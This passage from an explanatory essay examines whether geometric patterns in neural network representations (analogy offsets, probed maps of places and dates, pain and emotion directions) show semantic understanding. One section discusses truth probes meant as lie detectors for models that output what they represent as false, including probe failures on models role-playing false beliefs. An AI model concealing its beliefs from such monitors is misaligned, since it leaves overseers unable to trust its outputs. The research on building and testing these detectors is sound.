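# Geometric structure in learned representations as evidence for semantic understanding

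## What the geometry is, and what it could be evidence for

An artificial neural network turns each input, like a word or a photograph, into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so a list of a thousand numbers gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Researchers often find recognisable patterns in these points, such as months lying on a circle, cities forming a rough map, and similar colours sitting close together. The representational geometry of a set of these points consists of the distances, angles, directions and shapes they form.

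Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *What's in an embedding?*, argues that large language models, which generate text by predicting one word after another, develop a "geometry"-like understanding that is adequate for many applications but unreliable and weak at inference. Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean* compares a model's word coordinates to positions in interstellar space, which locate points only relative to one another. The two hardly differ about where the points lie, but they disagree about what the patterns show.

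### Points, angles and probes

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a word, sentence or image. Meta's Llama 3 uses 4,096 numbers per word and OpenAI's GPT-3 used 12,288, according to Quanta Magazine. The simplest kind, the static embedding, gives each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about a river as in one about money. A language model computes in layers, each of which takes the vectors from the layer before and produces new ones. The vector at a given layer and position in the text is called an activation, and the activations for "bank" can differ between the two sentences. Embeddings and activations are both representations in the weak sense that they are patterns of numbers a network produces for an input, which leaves open whether they also stand for something.

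The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the matching coordinates, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Suppose three words have the invented vectors dog = (3, 4, 0), cat = (4, 3, 0) and chair = (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. Multiplying the dog and cat vectors number by number and adding the products gives 12 + 12 + 0 = 24. Dividing by the product of their lengths, 5 × 5, gives a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine is 12/25 = 0.48 for dog and chair, and 9/25 = 0.36 for cat and chair. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. Doubling every number in the dog vector changes none of these values, because the cosine doesn't depend on length.

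Nobody can look at 4,096 dimensions directly. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along two of these directions gives a flat picture, which may show a circle or a map. The picture leaves out any variation in the other directions.

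A researcher using a linear probe instead starts from a property, such as a city's latitude, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b predicts that property from an activation h. The property is decodable if the prediction works on inputs that were not used in the fitting. Success on the fitted inputs doesn't count, because with 4,096 coordinates a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 points, even a random one, unless the points lie in some special arrangement.

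Probe accuracy also depends on how the researcher describes the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes on the same model for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

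Interpreting cosines requires more caution than interpreting probes. At its last step, a language model scores each candidate next word by multiplying a context vector and the word's vector coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that these scores don't determine the angles between word vectors. For example, if dog, cat and chair are such vectors, we can multiply the third coordinate of every word vector by ten and divide the third coordinate of every context vector by ten. All the scores and predictions stay the same, but chair changes from (0, 3, 4) to (0, 3, 40), and its cosine with dog drops from 0.48 to 0.06. The training objective depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor either set of angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation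 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, extend the point to principal components, which also depend on how angles and lengths are measured, unlike the difference between two vectors.

### From Firth to king and queen

The idea that a word's position among other words is related to its meaning is older than neural language models. Papers on word embeddings regularly quote the British linguist J.R. Firth, who wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) found that Firth was describing only one "mode of meaning", which comes from a word's habitual neighbours. He recognised several others, and held that linguistic analysis had to start from the social situation in which people speak. The work of the American linguist Zellig Harris fits the modern use better. Harris argued in 1954 that we can work out how words relate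 in meaning from how much their surroundings in text overlap. In his example, "oculist" shares almost all its surroundings with "eye-doctor" but only some with "lawyer".

Latent semantic analysis put something like this into practice around 1990. The method starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each document, then uses singular value decomposition to compress it into a short vector for each word. Brunila and LaViolette note that papers from that wave of research generally cited neither Firth nor Harris. The work was linked to these linguists later, which is a reason not to treat Firth's sentence as a theory that word vectors have since confirmed.

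Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) made the geometry famous in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They took word vectors from a network trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. To answer a question of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. For king minus man plus woman, the result was very close to the vector for queen. On 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", the method got 39.6% right. Vectors from latent semantic analysis, trained on the same text, got at most 16.5%, and guessing would have scored a small fraction of one per cent.

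If the method works, the four words form a parallelogram. Cognitive scientists had proposed this model of analogy long before, as Chen, Peterson and Griffiths note in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017). Word statistics alone can largely produce the parallelograms. Mikolov then moved to Google, where the group built word2vec, a faster method. Its paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), reported that the vector for Madrid, minus Spain's, plus France's, is closest to the vector for Paris, and suggested that simple vector arithmetic could yield "a non-obvious degree of language understanding". Researchers thus linked the geometry to understanding at about the time they found the result.

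The standard analogy test is flawed because it excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced its 19,544 questions in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* and mentioned the exclusion in a parenthesis. For king − man + woman, the program can't answer "king", "man" or "woman". In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) removed this restriction. The nearest word was then the one the offset was added to, "king" in this example, in 93% of cases, and another word from the question in 5%. This happens because "man" and "woman" lie close together, so adding the small difference between them to "king" gives a point near "king". In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) found that removing the restriction reduced accuracy on the standard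 set from 0.74 to 0.21.

Excluding the question's words is a problem because the offset often does not determine which of the remaining words is chosen. Linzen ignored the offset and returned the nearest neighbour of the third word, which solved 70% of the plural questions. Moving in the opposite direction from the offset still solved 45%. An offset also need not represent the relation its two words suggest. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that the top answer to "man is to apple as woman is to what?" is "apples", and that the man–woman pair solved 76% of the test's plural category. The exclusion rule also distorted a well-known argument about prejudice, because a program that may not return "doctor" cannot give the neutral answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?"

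In the word vectors that Linzen examined most closely, the offset method scored 0.60 on average, 0.36 more than the nearest-neighbour shortcut, and Linzen grants that a sensible person would also rule out the words in the question. But the method's success is uneven. Its accuracy was 69% on questions that went from American cities to their states and 17% on the same questions in reverse, although the offset is the same apart from its sign. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a rival set of static embeddings, reached 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. So some relations correspond to fairly consistent offsets in some sets of vectors, but the king-and-queen example makes the pattern look far more general than it is.

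### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea of a steady offset between word vectors to the activations of large models. It holds that a network encodes a concept, such as whether a text is in French or English, as a direction in its activation space. The strong version applies to every concept the network uses, and the weak version to only some of them.

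The strong version is probably false as it stands. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week and the months, which language models arrange in circles. No failure can refute the weak version, because it only makes a claim about "some" concepts. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who invokes the hypothesis to specify the model, layer, concept, data and tolerable error. Few do, even though the number of new papers using the phrase rose from 2 in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

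Park and colleagues distinguish three senses of "encodes as a direction." The differences between matched pairs (king and queen, man and woman) may all point the same way, a linear probe may be able to measure the concept, or adding a vector to the activations may change the concept in the output without changing other concepts. They prove that the three senses can be unified at a model's last step, given a suitable way of measuring angles. The proof does not cover the middle layers, where most experiments find the clearest linear structure, as Lee and colleagues observe. Yao and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis a family of claims. In their scheme, even the circle of months need not count against linearity, because a circle lies in a two-dimensional plane and "linear" does not limit a concept to one dimension.

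### Five claims that are easy to run together

Suppose that someone plots a model's activations for the names of the months and a circle appears. At least five different claims might follow, each bolder than the last:

1. The month is decodable: a probe can recover it from the activations.
2. The activations are organised by month: neighbouring months lie near each other, in calendar order.
3. The network uses that organisation: shifting an activation from March to June changes the output as the circle predicts.
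4. The organisation is about the world: it stands for the months themselves, beyond any regularity in how people write their names.
5. The network understands what it reads about months.

Decodability does not show how a representation is organised, because a probe needs only one good direction among thousands. For example, one coordinate of a model's activations could be +1 for French text and −1 for English, while the other 4,095 are +1 or −1 at random. A probe that reads the one coordinate would always identify the language. Yet the average squared distance between two texts would be 8,190 if they share a language and 8,194 if they do not, so language would barely affect which texts lie close together, and no principal component would single it out.

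Showing that representations are organised does not show that the network uses that organisation. In the word2vec experiments, researchers subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", but the training task, predicting nearby words, never requires that calculation. In a larger network, too, later layers may not use the structure found in an earlier one. To find out whether they do, researchers have to intervene by altering the activations in a running network and observing the output. Neuroscientists do the same with brains. Activity in the fusiform face area correlates with seeing faces, but the better evidence that the brain uses this activity is that electrically stimulating the area makes people see face-like things and damage to it impairs face recognition.

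Knowing that a system uses an internal state does not settle what the state is about. In frogs, for example, one part of the brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the snap at prey, so the frog certainly uses the signal. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and usability* that researchers have known this for decades and still disagree over whether the signal means "frog food" or "small moving object". A more deflationary reading is available for a language model, since its circle of months might help it predict text and be about nothing except text.

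Something can also be about the world without understanding it. A street map is about a city, and its layout preserves the city's distances, but nobody thinks the map understands the city. Theories of understanding disagree about what else a system would need.

The five claims are ordered by boldness, but the bolder ones don't logically depend on the others. A network might use information in a format that no linear probe can read, in which case a failed probe would not be evidence that the network doesn't use the information. A system might also understand the calendar without arranging the months in a circle.

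People confuse these claims partly because "representation" has no agreed meaning. Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort its uses into three levels. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. At Level 2, the information must bear on the system's goals, be in a format the system could readily use, or both. Signals leaving the retina contain information about the identity of the object in view, but it is too entangled for the brain to use without much more processing. At Level 3, the state must causally affect what the system does. Linear probing and comparing distances between representations belong to Level 2, while interventions belong to Level 3.

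Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits some research. Problems arise when researchers use evidence from one level to support a conclusion at another. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their publications, and none did the reverse. Baker and colleagues also write that a system could plausibly have representations at all three levels and still lack genuine understanding.

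### How far a pattern should move a judgement

A geometric pattern could be a necessary condition for understanding, a sufficient condition, or evidence of it. A necessary condition is one without which understanding is impossible, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Evidence is any observation that is more probable if a claim is true than if it is false, and it need not be a condition of either kind. People arguing about understanding often overlook this third role and treat a pattern as worthless unless it proves the matter.

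The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a pattern supports the claim that a system understands. It is the probability of seeing the pattern in a system that understands, divided by the probability of seeing it in one that does not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If a pattern turns up in 90% of systems that understand and 80% of those that do not, someone who starts at even odds and then finds the pattern should move to odds of 9 to 8. This raises the probability from 50% to about 53%. If the pattern appeared in only 10% of systems without understanding, the odds would rise to 9 to 1.

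With the original figures, failing to find the pattern would be more informative than finding it. The pattern is missing from a tenth of the systems that understand and a fifth of those that don't, so its absence would lower even odds to 1 to 2, or about 33%. Finding more patterns helps only if they are independent. Ten independent patterns of this strength would raise even odds to a little over 3 to 1, but ten that all come from the same regularities in text may be hardly better evidence than one.

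The percentages are invented, and nobody has real ones for understanding, because measuring them would require a set of systems whose understanding is undisputed. For more modest claims, researchers can check how often a pattern appears where it should mean nothing. Park and colleagues argued that concepts that can vary independently, such as French versus English and male versus female, should be at right angles under their measure of angle, and reported evidence for this. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to concepts without natural opposites, such as "animal".

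*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found such right angles practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. High dimensionality explains much of this. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero and typically differs from it by about 1/64, which puts the angle within about a degree of 90. We would therefore expect a nearly right angle between two concept directions even if they meant nothing, so finding one has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

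## Reading places, dates and feelings out of activations

Much of the evidence about what language models represent comes from studies that use linear probes to decode properties from activations. A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, but researchers have often concluded much more, including that language models contain rough maps of the world and a representation of pain.

### How a decoding study works

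Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry information about where cities are. The stimuli are city names with known latitudes. The researcher sets some of the names aside for testing, runs every name through the model and saves the activation at one layer, usually at the name's last token. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads text.) The remaining names serve to fit the probe. Because an activation has thousands of coordinates, the usual method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

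Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the latitude of city i and hᵢ is its activation. The last term penalises large weights, with λ setting the size of the penalty. This makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training names. The researcher then applies the trained probe to the names set aside.

For a numerical property such as latitude, the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for:

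R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

Suppose three test cities lie at latitudes 0, 30 and 60, and the probe predicts 10, 30 and 50. The squared errors add up to 200, and the squared distances from the mean latitude of 30 add up to 1,800, so R² is 1 − 200/1,800, or about 0.89. Predicting 30 for every city would give an R² of 0, and predicting 60, 30 and 0 would give −3. A negative R² means that the probe did worse than always predicting the mean.

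For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence describes pain, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two pain sentences score 5 and 2, and two other sentences score 3 and 1, the pain sentence scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

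### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this method to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Three of their datasets contained places, with 39,585 from around the world and others from the United States and New York City. The other three contained 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, artworks with release dates, and newspaper headlines with publication dates. On held-out places around the world, the probes reached an R² of 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. For years of death, they reached 0.79 and 0.84. For New York City, they reached only 0.22 and 0.36, probably because few people write about most of the city's schools and bridges.

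Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks, which can read information in more complicated formats, did only slightly better than linear probes. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude also made little difference, but adding ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the probe's predictions for the held-out places, the continents appeared in roughly the right positions.

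They presented the result as evidence on a wider dispute, over whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something that reflects the real world. They concluded that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim to have found a complete one, and they acknowledged that a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. (They also altered single neurons, which changed some predictions.)

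Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could recover a map that the model doesn't contain. Suppose a model has separate directions for "in Norway", "in France" and "in Kenya", all at right angles to each other, so that France is no closer to Norway than to Kenya in the activations. A latitude probe can still place every town in these countries at about the right latitude by giving the Norwegian direction a weight of 62, the French one 46 and the Kenyan one 0, but the geography comes from the labels that the researcher used to fit the probe.

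To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and fitted the probe on the rest. They then measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. Leaving out the country raised this share from 7% to 16% for the largest model, while chance would give 50%. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for features the model itself had learned, and noted that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

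### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For comparison, they randomly assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

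A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the hidden-layer probe could have got most of its answers by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, and using it instead of accuracy can reverse a conclusion about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first.

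Some researchers criticise selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why memorisation should be penalised when learning a language involves so much of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so the control score reflects the representation as well as the probe. Control tasks would also reveal little about the Llama-2 map, because the probe was tested on names that were not in its training data, and it could not have memorised random coordinates for those places.

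Another check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant brain responses because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper compares probes on BERT, a pretrained language model, with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the pretrained model distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies.

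*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used probes to decode drug-likeness from the activations of a molecule-designing network. The probes scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Their scores did not reflect what the network had gained from training, since only the trained network could produce good molecules that chemists could make.

Random networks do so well partly because, with enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows this and includes a simulation in which a network received a scrambled encoding of a point in a square and a linear probe tried to recover the point's two coordinates. About 100 random features were enough for an R² close to 1.

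Kutluozen and colleagues distinguished a trained network from a random one by running the regression backwards, predicting the network's features from the point's coordinates. This works only if the coordinates account for most of the variation among the features. At a width of 1,024, the reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without the penalty, and about 0.2 for a random network, although the ordinary probe succeeded on all three. Six pretrained vision models fell in between. They had more structure than a random network, but the properties of the scene did not dominate their features. The reverse test can therefore show whether a representation is largely organised by a property or merely allows it to be decoded. Like the ordinary probe, the test is linear, so it can miss an orderly but curved arrangement.

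An untrained network can pass on only what its input contains. A picture contains the positions of the objects in it, and a film review contains words such as "awful", which a probe can learn to associate with bad reviews even if each word's vector is random. But the letters of "Nairobi" contain next to nothing about latitude, so most of the information in the Llama-2 map must come from training. A baseline in the *Dead Salmons* paper suggests that a large part of such a map may already be in the trained input embeddings. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the embeddings of place names gave an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. When the weights of all the layers above were randomised, the R² at the last layer was still about 0.38, though the trained layers did better.

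### The same map from static word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) replaced the language model with static embeddings but kept Gurnee and Tegmark's places, historical figures and split between training and test items. It represented each name as the average of the fixed vectors for its words, so the vector for "Canary Islands" was the average of those for "canary" and "islands". Across three sets of embeddings, R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

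The vectors contain this information because people use different words when they write about different regions. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west had vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue". No single word of this kind is enough to locate a city, but a probe can combine hundreds of them.

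Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. Each vector is trained to predict both the words around links to its article and the other articles linked with it. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. The correlations measure how well each method orders places within the same country.

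| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, identified places | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
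| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

For year of death, the vectors for identified people reached 0.80 and Llama-2-7B reached 0.82, a difference too small to be reliable.

The comparison favors the static vectors because Barenholtz matched each name to the right article before the test, whereas a language model has to work out from the name alone which place or person it refers to. The entity vectors and the place data also both came from Wikipedia. Barenholtz accepts both points and calls the entity vectors an existence proof. They show that fixed associations can support most of the decoding once the referent is known, but not that a language model does nothing more.

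Llama-2 is also clearly better on places, by a wider margin than R² shows. Pythia and the entity vectors have almost the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. Because R² depends on squared errors, a few places put on the wrong side of the world can lower it a lot, so it is a poor measure of how precisely a method locates an ordinary town.

R² is also a weak measure of a map because countries lie much further apart than most places within a country, so nearly all the variation in the coordinates is between countries. Barenholtz built an "oracle" that is given each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. It scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above any of the models, even though it puts Marseille and Lille at the same point. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for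 the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. A model could therefore score 0.91 even if its activations mostly separate places by country, as Gurnee and Tegmark had feared.

The same holds for dates. Predicting a person's year from their century alone gives an R² that rounds to 1.00, because the historical figures span nearly 2,800 years. The median error was 95 years for Llama-2 and 175 for GloVe. Among people from the same century, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true years at only 0.12.

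Activations can contain local geography even when a probe orders places within countries poorly. A probe fitted to the whole world reduces its error most by getting the countries right, and may miss weaker signals about position within them. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that the country label could predict and fitted a new probe to what was left. This probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original. After also removing what static word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations therefore contain a fair amount of local geography that static word vectors do not account for, which is better evidence for a map than the R² of 0.91.

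Barenholtz also held out each continent in turn, and every representation failed. R² was negative for the word vectors, the entity vectors and both language models, with Llama-2 scoring −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. If the probe had been reading an axis that runs steadily from south to north, training on four continents should have been enough for it to work on the fifth. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes did better when a country was held out, but its neighbours were still in the training data.

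The failure is evidence against a single pair of straight axes for the whole world, but weaker evidence against other kinds of map. No straight axis can follow longitude's jump from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, and the model might arrange places on a curved surface. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) explores this possibility with Gurnee and Tegmark's data, fitting curved features of place and time to Llama-2-7B instead of single directions. The language models also transferred slightly better across time. With whole periods of history held out, Llama-2 reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the static vectors stayed below zero.

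An R² of about 0.8 for coordinates is weak evidence for a world model, because vectors that nobody would credit with one reach it too. The better evidence is that Llama-2 makes smaller errors, retains some local ordering, and identifies the referent from the name. Barenholtz leaves open whether these differences reflect a finer version of the same word associations or something different in kind.

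### Pain and emotion

Researchers have used similar methods to make claims about states closer to feeling. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their main dataset has 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, and 100 controls about fear, other negative emotions, bad news, harmless bodily sensations and neutral events. Each ends with "I feel:", and the researchers read the activation at that point. They subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences, then removed from this difference the directions along which the controls varied most. A sentence's score is its position along the resulting direction.

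On held-out sentences, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all 25 models. Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 from averaged static vectors processed in the same way. A simple keyword classifier reached only 0.73, which rules out an explanation based on particular words but not one based on vocabulary more broadly, because a sentence about a knife and a finger can resemble other sentences about injury without sharing a keyword with them. The language models had a larger advantage in separating pain from intense pleasure. They did so in every case, while the static vectors did so only weakly, at 0.66 to 0.71.

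The claim that the direction is specific to pain, rather than distress in general, was at first based on its low cosines with the directions for fear (0.12) and negative emotion (0.21). But the method subtracts an average that includes the fear and negative-emotion sentences, which pushes the pain direction away from both. Tagliabue and colleagues reported that the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77 when they instead built every direction by comparison with neutral sentences. Barenholtz found almost the same pattern in static vectors. The only clear difference was the overlap with sadness, which was 0.38 in the language models and 0.10 to 0.19 in the static vectors.

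In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own static baseline. It separated pain sentences from controls about as well as Barenholtz's did, but it did not reproduce how scores on the language models' pain axis depend on who is suffering. The researchers had written 420 short conversations. In some, a user insults or threatens the model, and in others the user is suffering. In the language models, harm to the model scored on average 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain axis than the user's suffering. In four sets of static embeddings, the gap ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. When the researchers changed insults to the model into users' insults to themselves ("You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot"), the score fell in at least 22 of the 25 models, although nearly all the words stayed the same.

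This is good evidence that the direction depends on context as well as vocabulary. The step from there to the model's own pain is much larger. Tagliabue and colleagues read the activations where the model is about to reply, so, as they point out, the direction might track the pain of whoever is speaking at that moment rather than the model's own. A user's migraine or broken arm scored lowest of all 21 types of conversation, below casual chat. This is what one would hope for if the direction tracks harm to the model, but it is odd for a direction that came from sentences about pain, a fifth of them about physical pain. (Tagliabue and colleagues also steered models with the direction, which changed their choices, though *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that models do not report an injected pain state.)

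According to Barenholtz, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found emotion directions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having the model write short stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They told the model never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, so that the directions would capture concepts rather than words. The direction for each emotion was the average activation over its stories minus the average over the other stories, after a similar removal of unrelated variation.

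Because the original stories are not public, Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated from the same instructions with a different model. Averaged static word vectors distinguished each emotion from the rest with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics, and identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% by chance. Directions built only from the vector for the emotion's name reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. In one of the original stories about desperation, a man faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife. The story never uses the word "desperate", but its other words are typical of desperate situations, so banning the emotion's name does not remove the verbal cues to it.

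Averaging the words of a text discards their order, so "Ann comforts Ben" and "Ben comforts Ann" get the same vector. This baseline therefore cannot reproduce any emotion representation that depends on who feels what. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), summarising the Claude study, describes separate representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The study also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Barenholtz expects results like these, along with steering, to provide the best evidence about the model itself.

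### Truth probes and the word "not"

A test that separates a property from the vocabulary that goes with it has to change one and keep the other. Negation can reverse a statement's truth while changing only one word, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France." Probes that predict whether a statement is true are attractive as lie detectors because they might reveal when a model outputs something its activations represent as false.

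Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, evaluated two such methods and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Probes trained on affirmative statements did not generalize to negated ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a 2024 explanation that attributes this failure to a component of the learned direction that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

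A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the truth of a statement shifts the activation by

t · g + t · s · p

where g and p are two directions at right angles. In affirmative sentences, where s = +1, the shift is t(g + p), so a probe trained only on these learns the direction g + p. In negated sentences the shift is t(g − p), and the probe's score is

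t(g − p) · (g + p) = t(‖g‖² − ‖p‖²)

If g and p are equally long, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If p is longer, the probe systematically labels true negated sentences as false, even though it would have scored very well on affirmative sentences across any number of topics. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences helps, because averaging g + p and g − p leaves g.

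Later probes have done better. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) attributes much of the failure to the models rather than the probes. It trained probes on affirmative statements in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, tested them on negated statements, and found more consistent truth directions in the more capable models. However, it counted a probe as generalising if its AUC was above 0.5, which is a low standard.

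*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) ran eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying or deception on answers that models gave while role-playing a persona with false beliefs, and many of the probes failed. A model may still encode the facts when a probe fails. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes earlier work in which researchers fitted new linear probes on contexts where a model was answering untruthfully, using the correct answers as labels. These probes recovered the truth nearly as well as in honest contexts, but along a direction that the original probes had not learned.

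## How word statistics alone produce circles, lines and parallelograms

Barenholtz recovered latitudes from static word vectors, which contain only information about which words occur near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how such vectors can contain a map and why the months form a circle in them. The core of the explanation is simple enough to work through by hand.

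### From word counts to coordinates

Suppose we count how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large body of text. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a randomly chosen word is word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of i and j. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence of two words measures how far they depart from this:

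Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

It is 0 for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that do so three times as often. It lies between −2 and 2, and for pairs not too far from chance it is very close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ.

These values form a square table with one row and one column for each word. An eigenvector of the table is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the table. The factor by which it grows is its eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues build on an earlier result that word2vec, in effect, finds the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If the nth eigenvector vₙ has length 1 and eigenvalue λₙ, the nth coordinate of word i is

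vₙ(i) × √|λₙ|

The counts therefore determine the geometry, and we can calculate it without training a network.

### A circle of seasons

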